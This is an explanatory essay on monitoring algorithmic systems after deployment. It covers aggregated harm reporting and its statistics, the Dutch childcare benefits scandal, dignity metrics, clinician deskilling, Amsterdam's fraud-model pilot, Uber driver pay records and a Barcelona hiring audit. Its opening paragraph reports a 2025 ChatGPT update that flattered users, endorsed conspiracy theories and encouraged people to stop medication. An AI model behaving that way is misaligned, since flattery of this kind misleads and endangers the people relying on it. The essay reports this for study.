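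Social media exposes problems faster than any database, but it favours the same kind of harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that social media worked in this case because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that affects a small group, or that looks dull in a screenshot, would not spread in the same way.

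Dai and colleagues propose a scheme that collects reports about one particular system from anyone it affects, combines them over time and leads to action when a pattern appears. For example, a hospital might gather doctors' reports about software that writes up appointments and discover that the software tends to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. An incident database can't do this, because its entries concern hundreds of different systems. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI, although aviation and vaccine safety have had them for decades.

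### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

Such a scheme needs a way to tell whether a group's complaints are unusually common. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants but 17.5% of the people who report unfair treatment, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

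This could mean that the lender treats the group worse, or that its members are quicker to complain. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports of harm divided by the number of actual harms. If 100 people suffer a harm and 20 reports come in, the ratio is 0.2. Reports from people who suffered no harm count too, so a group that often complains without cause has a higher ratio. It follows from the definitions that

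over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Nobody can calculate the report-to-incidence ratio from the reports alone, because the number of actual harms is unknown. But an analyst may be willing to assume a limit on it. Suppose no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average. Then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must have a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4. Its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

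The analyst can instead make separate assumptions about true and false reports. Suppose a group files 1.5 times its expected share of reports. If its unharmed members report as often as the average user and its harmed members report twice as often, then the share of the group that suffered harm is at least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or half. That share would be alarming for almost any system, even though the assumptions allow for many unfounded complaints.

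Reports arrive one at a time, and retesting the data after each one would normally produce too many false alarms. One of the paper's tests avoids this by imitating a gambler. For each group, the gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly stakes part of the money on the next report coming from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to make money only if the group's over-representation exceeds the chosen threshold. For example, if a group has 10% of users and the threshold is 1.75, the bet is fair when 17.5% of reports come from the group. A gambler who stakes 8.75% of the money on this bet ends up with 41% more money if the next report comes from the group and loses the stake if it doesn't.

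If a group is below the threshold, the chance of ever turning £1 into £290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm at £290, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs. That limit covers only mistakes about a group's share of reports. The test can't check the assumption about how readily the group complains.

The method requires operators to know what share of users each group makes up, and they often don't. If two groups are over-represented in the reports by the same factor, the test also tends to flag the larger one first, so problems affecting small groups again take longer to detect.

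### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports. Covid-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later studies established that young men are most affected. The researchers took the myocarditis reports that US authorities had received, put them in date order and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a threshold of 2.

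The gambling test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The researchers think the test might have revealed the pattern with less data than the original studies used, though they are cautious about exact timelines.

The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew to look for myocarditis. Vaccine reporting also avoids most of the obstacles that stop people from complaining about AI. Patients know they were vaccinated, a doctor can diagnose the condition, and health professionals and manufacturers have a duty to report, so the count doesn't depend on patients alone.

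The second test is closer to the AI case. It used real US mortgage decisions from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities even after accounting for applicants' finances. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Dai and colleagues examined applications to three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

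No complaints existed for these decisions, so the researchers simulated them. In one version, the probability that a refused applicant would report ranged from 90% for those with healthy finances to 10% for those in the worst financial position. In another, every refused applicant reported. The third reversed the first pattern, so most reports came from people whom the lender had better reason to refuse. The table gives results from the gambling test, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

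| Who reports | Reports before first alarm (threshold 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (threshold 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups that the test flagged first did have a higher risk, even when most of the complaints were unfounded. A higher threshold flagged groups at somewhat greater risk but needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. With a threshold of 1.6 and mostly unfounded complaints, a different, quicker test raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had just 1.05 times the average risk.

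These results depend on people reporting far more often than they probably would. If only one refused applicant in a hundred complained, it would take about 52,000 refusals to collect the 519 reports in the second row. The invented complaints also depended only on an applicant's finances, not on race, sex or age. The test therefore omits that a group could complain less because its members distrust the lender, don't know where to complain or don't expect anyone to listen.

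### When the worst-affected group reports least

That possibility is the method's main weakness. Suppose a system has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them in group B, and it harms 20% of group B (200 people) and 10% of everyone else (900 people). One in ten of the 900 reports the harm. The next table shows what happens as the harmed members of group B become less likely to report it.

| Share of harms that group B reports | Reports from B | Reports from others | B's share of reports | Over-representation |
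|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 90 | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 90 | 5.3% | 0.5 |

In the first row, group B stands out. In the second, its members suffer twice as much harm but are half as likely to report it, so they file exactly their share of complaints, and the complaints no longer reveal the extra harm. In the third, group B appears to be treated best. Collecting more reports would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

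The guarantee still holds in all three cases because it covers only the groups that the test flags. If the analyst's limit on over-reporting is right, a flagged group faces a higher risk. But a group that isn't flagged may also face a higher risk and under-report its harms. Raising the threshold to guard against groups that complain readily makes these under-reporting groups harder to detect. At a threshold of 1.75, a group that reports its harms half as often as average has to suffer 3.5 times the average rate of harm before the test can flag it.

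An operator can get around this by measuring how much each group under-reports, which Dai and colleagues describe as a separate research problem. The operator could ask a random sample of users what happened to them instead of waiting for reports. In the example, sampling about 200 people from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 10%, if they answered. An insurer could likewise have independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

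A survey can reveal a harm only if people can tell that something went wrong. The women who never saw the mechanic's advert would have had nothing to tell an interviewer, so researchers needed an experiment to find that harm.

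## Loss of dignity, which the metrics leave out

A person can get the right decision and still have good reason to complain. Suppose a benefits office stops a mother's payments, demands one receipt after another and never tells her what it suspects, then clears her of fraud after a year. The office would count her case as a correct decision in its statistics.

Dignity here means four things that someone could check in a case file.

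| Part of dignity | What to check | How a correct, fast decision can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Being judged as an individual | Did anyone consider the facts of this case? | A lender refuses everyone in a postcode, including one applicant who would indeed have defaulted |
| Being given reasons | Can the person tell what counted against them? | An office refuses a claim within seconds for a valid reason, but the letter doesn't mention it |
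| Being heard | Could the person respond before the decision took effect, to someone able to change it? | A landlord's software correctly detects unpaid rent, and the tenant first learns of it from an eviction notice |
| Not being a suspect without grounds | Did the suspicion rest on something the person did? | An office freezes payments to all foreign nationals, checks them and clears everyone |

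Accuracy measures whether a decision was correct, and speed measures how long it took. Neither depends on what the person could find out or say in the meantime. The office in the last row makes no wrong final decisions and could also be quick.

Reasons and hearings would arguably matter even if a system made no mistakes. Few people would accept a criminal court that never held trials, even if it convicted only the guilty. Reasons are also useful to someone who was correctly refused. An applicant who knows that a form was missing can send it next time.

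Individual judgment is harder to define, because every prediction treats a person as one of a type, and experienced officials do the same. It matters what the generalisation is based on and how much it harms the person. A record of late payments, unlike a place of birth, reflects something the person did. Reviewing someone's file again does little harm if they keep receiving payments in the meantime.

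### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks claims later, so a mistake can become a debt after the family has spent the money. From 2011, partly because of political choices, the office focused increasingly on fraud. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the office started using a risk model.

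The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, to give each application a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The office could hold back payment during the check and usually asked the parent for documents. The staff could not see which indicators had produced the score.

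An application can be incorrect without being fraudulent, so the model had the same proxy problem as the British welfare fraud system. Staff checked the applications it selected, which could also influence its later training.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough by itself to make it high. Records show that the model used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said its use began in 2013. Foreign nationals must live in the country lawfully to qualify for the benefit, but the model did not take residence status into account. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

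The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. But the office had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities, and in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Staff also used applicants' nationality when they investigated organised fraud, which the regulator found discriminatory too.

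The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The tax authority said this was because better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes. If so, at least some of the errors the indicator had helped to predict were probably due to difficulty with the form, not dishonesty. Judging by predictive performance alone, the office would have had no reason to remove the indicator while it still improved predictions.

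The director said the model was meant to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) argues that the authorities also had an incentive to recover money whether or not their accusations were correct.

The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. It asked them for more evidence, but often did not answer when they tried to find out what was wrong or missing, and it consistently refused to explain its decisions. Even a sympathetic official could not have told a parent why the model had selected an application. Many families had to repay thousands of euros, and some tens of thousands, which left them in serious debt.

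### Who exposed it

In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman concluded that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

The data protection authority also received two tips in 2017 that the office was using nationality to select parents for checks. The tax authority replied that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality as a selection criterion. In April 2019 the benefits director acknowledged that this reply was partly wrong and partly incomplete.

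Parents, their lawyers and a few members of parliament kept pressing for answers, and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair widely known. In May 2019 the two outlets reported that the regulator was looking into whether the tax authority had used nationality to choose whom to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019).

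A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the report also found institutional bias and said that authorities had hidden information. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021.

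The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the misuse of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

### The model, the officials and the law

The model was only part of the cause. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 1,200 a year, too few to account for tens of thousands of false accusations. Many cases began when a team of investigators suspected a childcare provider of organised fraud and then pursued the parents who used it. Officials also decided what evidence to demand and whether to explain themselves.

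The debts were so large because of the law and the way officials and judges interpreted it. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parent could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Under the strict interpretation, the parent had to repay the whole €8,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

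The model selected some of the people who came under suspicion, partly by nationality, without giving staff a reason. Under a milder law, a false alarm might have meant some lost time and a delayed payment for a parent. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a family could lose a year's benefit over any gap a check found in its paperwork. Making the model perfectly fair would not have changed that rule, and removing it would still have left parents with unexplained accusations and no hearing.

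Some of these problems continued after the scandal. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that in 2025 the regulator questioned whether other algorithms the tax authority used to select people for checks complied with privacy law. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested a later welfare model for bias in a pilot.

### Compensation in 2026

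Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are outstanding and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), says nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases are complete. Work has moved on to claims for additional damage.

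Parents can make these claims on a government website, MijnHerstel, where they enter their losses and may get an offer within a month. Or they can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which uses it to work out the damages. The SGH route takes about three times as long, and some parents first have to join a queue. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, puts the wait at 180 days.

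Four out of five claimants still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Both routes apply the same principles, so this suggests that many people will accept a long delay to be heard, though some may choose SGH because they expect a larger award or find the website difficult. The demand for SGH also creates a backlog. It settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the 2027 target.

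Compensation of €30,000 or more has also gone to at least 20,000 parents who should not have received it, according to seven sources who spoke to the newspaper *NRC*. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases helped to delay payments to real victims. The finance ministry is not reclaiming the money.

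The law is still changing. In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available to parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). A ruling published in November held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

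### How people judge decisions by algorithms

Experiments suggest that people object to some automated decisions much more than others. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked people to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy for hiring and evaluating employees. Participants linked their negative feelings to the dehumanising experience of being evaluated by a machine.

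In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on automated decisions about things such as loans and insurance. Participants' concerns included being treated arbitrarily, being judged by generalising from other people, and indignity. The style of explanation affected their judgments mainly when they could compare several styles. An office therefore can't assume that adding an explanation will make a decision feel fair.

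Other people prefer to have an algorithm decide. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020), a survey experiment with 958 people, found that participants often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Someone who has dealt with a prejudiced official may have good reason to prefer an automated decision.

These studies mostly asked people to imagine a decision, which is different from losing a benefit. People's approval of a decision is also an imperfect measure of dignity. They may be content with a quick automated decision in their favor that gives no reasons, then discover they needed those reasons when the next decision goes against them.

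### Hidden loss of skill among professionals

AI can also affect the dignity of the people who work with it, if their job becomes approving decisions they used to make. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The system proposed doses, and clinicians reviewed and adjusted them.

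The study involved 42 people at one North American hospital system with five sites: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and eight administrators. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 "think-aloud" sessions, in which clinicians described their thoughts as they worked.

The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning was 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

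Some of the clinicians felt their judgment was getting worse. An experienced oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," and reported noticing less often when something was wrong with a complex plan. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four alternative plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they planned more slowly without the system than they used to. Others feared becoming "button-pushers" or "bystanders in their own practice".

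These effects were not universal. Clinicians tended to be more careful with unusual cases, and some deliberately kept in practice. One made a plan without AI at least once a week. Another had colleagues guess the system's output before they saw it, with a free coffee for the closest guess.

The evidence that skills declined is weak because it consists mostly of people's own reports. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, the dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the exercise was informal and had no measured baseline. The study had no comparison group, and its findings come from one hospital system. Some quotations carry participant codes that do not appear in the paper's list of participants.

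Participants also had a reason to emphasise what people could do better than AI. During the study, the researchers added a feature that let clinicians see who had changed earlier plans and why. One team used these records to argue against a staff cut, pointing to 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed in a month. The missed breaches are a good reason to keep skilled staff, but the staff's jobs could also depend on this argument. The new feature also makes it harder to separate the effects of the AI from those of the researchers' intervention.

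### Measuring skill with the AI switched off

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often 19 experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The clinics used AI only on some days, so the researchers could still measure unassisted work.

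Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

A hospital that measured only assisted work could miss a decline like this. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI increased detection at every skill level in a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Even with that result, doctors could be getting worse on days when the AI is unavailable.

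But the Polish study did not prove that AI caused the decline. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have remained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

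Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
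|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using it. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a centre where half the examination rooms had AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). This weakens their explanation, though ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

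On this evidence, using AI may cause doctors to lose skill, but it does not always do so. A hospital can check by measuring their unassisted performance before installing a system and regularly afterward. It should also look at each doctor's results. In the Norwegian study, six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps after using AI than before, five found more and two found about the same number, although some of that variation was probably chance.

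### Monitoring dignity

An organisation can monitor parts of dignity without agreeing on a complete definition. Some critics consider the concept too vague to be useful. Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for people and their autonomy. An engineer could reasonably add that no alert can detect "disrespect". Both objections are to the general word, and the next table gives some examples of parts that can be monitored.

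| What to track | What it could have revealed in the Dutch case | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a specific reason | Staff did not know why the model had selected an application | A standard paragraph counts as a reason |
| People heard before a decision takes effect | The office could hold back payments before parents responded | A hearing counts even if nobody there can change the decision |
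| Suspicions later withdrawn or decisions reversed | Many accusations were false | People who don't appeal are missing |

Checking a sample of cases can prevent some of this. Each month, an independent reader could take 100 refusal letters and try to say what each applicant should correct or dispute. A letter that gave only a standard paragraph would fail this test. If the reader couldn't tell from 30 of the letters, the true share of unusable letters would probably be between 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

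For professionals, Ehsan and colleagues suggest tracking instant approvals, approvals without a written reason, and cases where people override the AI. One oncologist treated three quick approvals in a row as a signal to review a case without the AI. These signs are ambiguous, since an expert may quickly approve a simple plan because it is good. Tracking every click can also make people feel like suspects. The hospital in the study let clinicians, but not managers, see who had changed a plan, and kept those records separate from performance figures. The researchers tried out their suggestions in workshops with 17 new participants but did not test whether these preserve skills.

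Counts cannot capture everything people mean by dignity, because someone can receive a clear reason and a proper hearing and still feel humiliated. But an office can count most of the kinds of failures that occurred in the Dutch scandal.

A more serious objection is that hearings take time and other applicants have to wait. The office could not have interviewed all 583,000 households that received childcare benefit. But staff were already checking by hand the 100 applications the model selected each month, and they could have phoned each of those parents before withholding any money.

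## Audits and legal duties to look for harm

Someone has to decide to carry out random inspections, break down results by group or survey people who never complained. That could be the organisation that runs the system, an auditor it pays, a regulator, or outsiders who gather their own data.

The operator of an AI system has the best records but often the least reason to examine them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. A paid auditor can examine the system, but the client decides what to show and what to pay for. Regulators can demand records, but they tend to start from complaints and may get a misleading answer, as the Dutch data protection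 authority did in 2017. Outsiders can investigate any question they choose if they can get the data, but that can depend on the company's consent, as it did in the pymetrics study.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam wanted software to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a needless investigation can be distressing even for someone who ends up getting the benefit. The city hoped the software would let it investigate fewer people, and would choose them more accurately and with less bias than its caseworkers did.

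The model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 characteristics, not including gender or ethnicity, and sent any that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It was trained on past investigations, so any prejudice among earlier staff could have shaped it. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

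Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the results. For the first version of the model, the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
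| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so part of the difference may have come from the labellers.

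The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to a longer account published by the Pulitzer Center.

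To correct the nationality bias, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other past cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city reported in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated people more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

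The live pilot, in which flagged applicants could face a real investigation, ended in August 2023 after the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

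The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two directly. This may explain some of the disagreement.

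An inconclusive bias test is also plausible with so few cases. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but z would be about 1.4, so the difference could easily be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, and the rate for women were again 22% higher, z would be about 2.5, which is statistically significant.

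In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Some of the team had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, before the city tested the model on real decisions, a council of residents and interest groups had advised it to stop.

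Amsterdam then went back to using caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city knew this only because it had needed a baseline for the model. By 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

Amsterdam was unusually willing to look for harm in its model. Before launch, it had decided which groups to check, and it stopped when the results were bad. It still missed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that the correction for nationality widened that gap. The city hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. The journalists found the problem because the city gave them its documents as soon as they asked, and ran their tests for them on personal data it could not lawfully share. They had to trust the results the city sent back, and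 the city could not fully reproduce some of its own figures.

### What Uber drivers' records revealed

Uber's drivers had to use data protection law to get their records. Uber used to take a fixed share of each UK fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

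European and British law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, made such requests for drivers who volunteered. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, and nothing in them linked a fare to the pay for the same trip, so the researchers matched fares and pay by time.

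Uber had said that its share remained stable, and drivers' average share per trip was indeed still 75%. But their median share had fallen to 71%, and Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and lost money on others.

The average also hid that Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares, as Binns and colleagues found. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it instead takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving in 2023–2024 than in 2020–2022, up from £8.47 to £11.70. Some of that rise may be inflation, since the paper mentions adjusting only its pay figures.

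How much pay fell depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. By that definition, inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell by 3% in the year after dynamic pricing began, from £37.01 to £35.91. When the researchers also counted time spent waiting for a job, as a British employment tribunal had, pay fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Drivers still had to cover fuel, insurance and repairs out of that pay. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

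Of the 114 drivers with complete records for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became hard to predict. A model the researchers trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 scored −54. The next year's score rose to 0.89, so drivers who learned the new pattern may have been able to use it.

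These drivers volunteered from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The evidence on how Uber divided fares is stronger because it comes directly from the records of each trip.

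Uber responded, "We do not recognise the figures in this report", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said its UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. That total could rise even as hourly pay fell if there were more drivers or they worked longer hours.

Getting such records can take a court case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its algorithms' decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

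Regulators have acted against Uber too, but over a more visible harm. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, partly because software was blocking drivers' accounts. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million after finding that nobody at the company took part in some of these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The case took six years, even though drivers notice at once when the app locks them out. Uber said it would appeal.

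Uber's pay algorithm reached court only in September 2026, when Worker Info Exchange brought a claim in Amsterdam covering about 241,000 drivers. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that Worker Info Exchange accuses Uber of unlawfully using profiles of drivers to set pay. Uber rejects this and denies adjusting trip prices to individual drivers' behaviour.

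### Following job seekers through seven stages

An auditor with the operator's cooperation can see more than the output of a single algorithm. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The audit, funded by an EU research project, covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

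An employer sends the agency a vacancy, which goes to an analyst. The analyst turns it into search terms and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The platform returns a list of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit divides this process into seven stages, any of which could disadvantage a group.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. Galdón-Clavell found a different pattern in who was shortlisted for which jobs.

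| Jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in other work. The agency also matched women to vacancies with a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 a year lower than for men, and women's matches had lower minimum salaries in 15 of 20 sectors.

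The data included no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the data. The audit could not establish which. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the gap, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

The audit couldn't establish why women did worse. It had no information on skills or experience, and 24% of the records didn't give a gender. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or which search terms they used. The company that owns the platform had not told the agency how the platform ranks candidates. The agency didn't consistently find out what employers did with its shortlists, so the reassuring figure on hiring is based on incomplete records.

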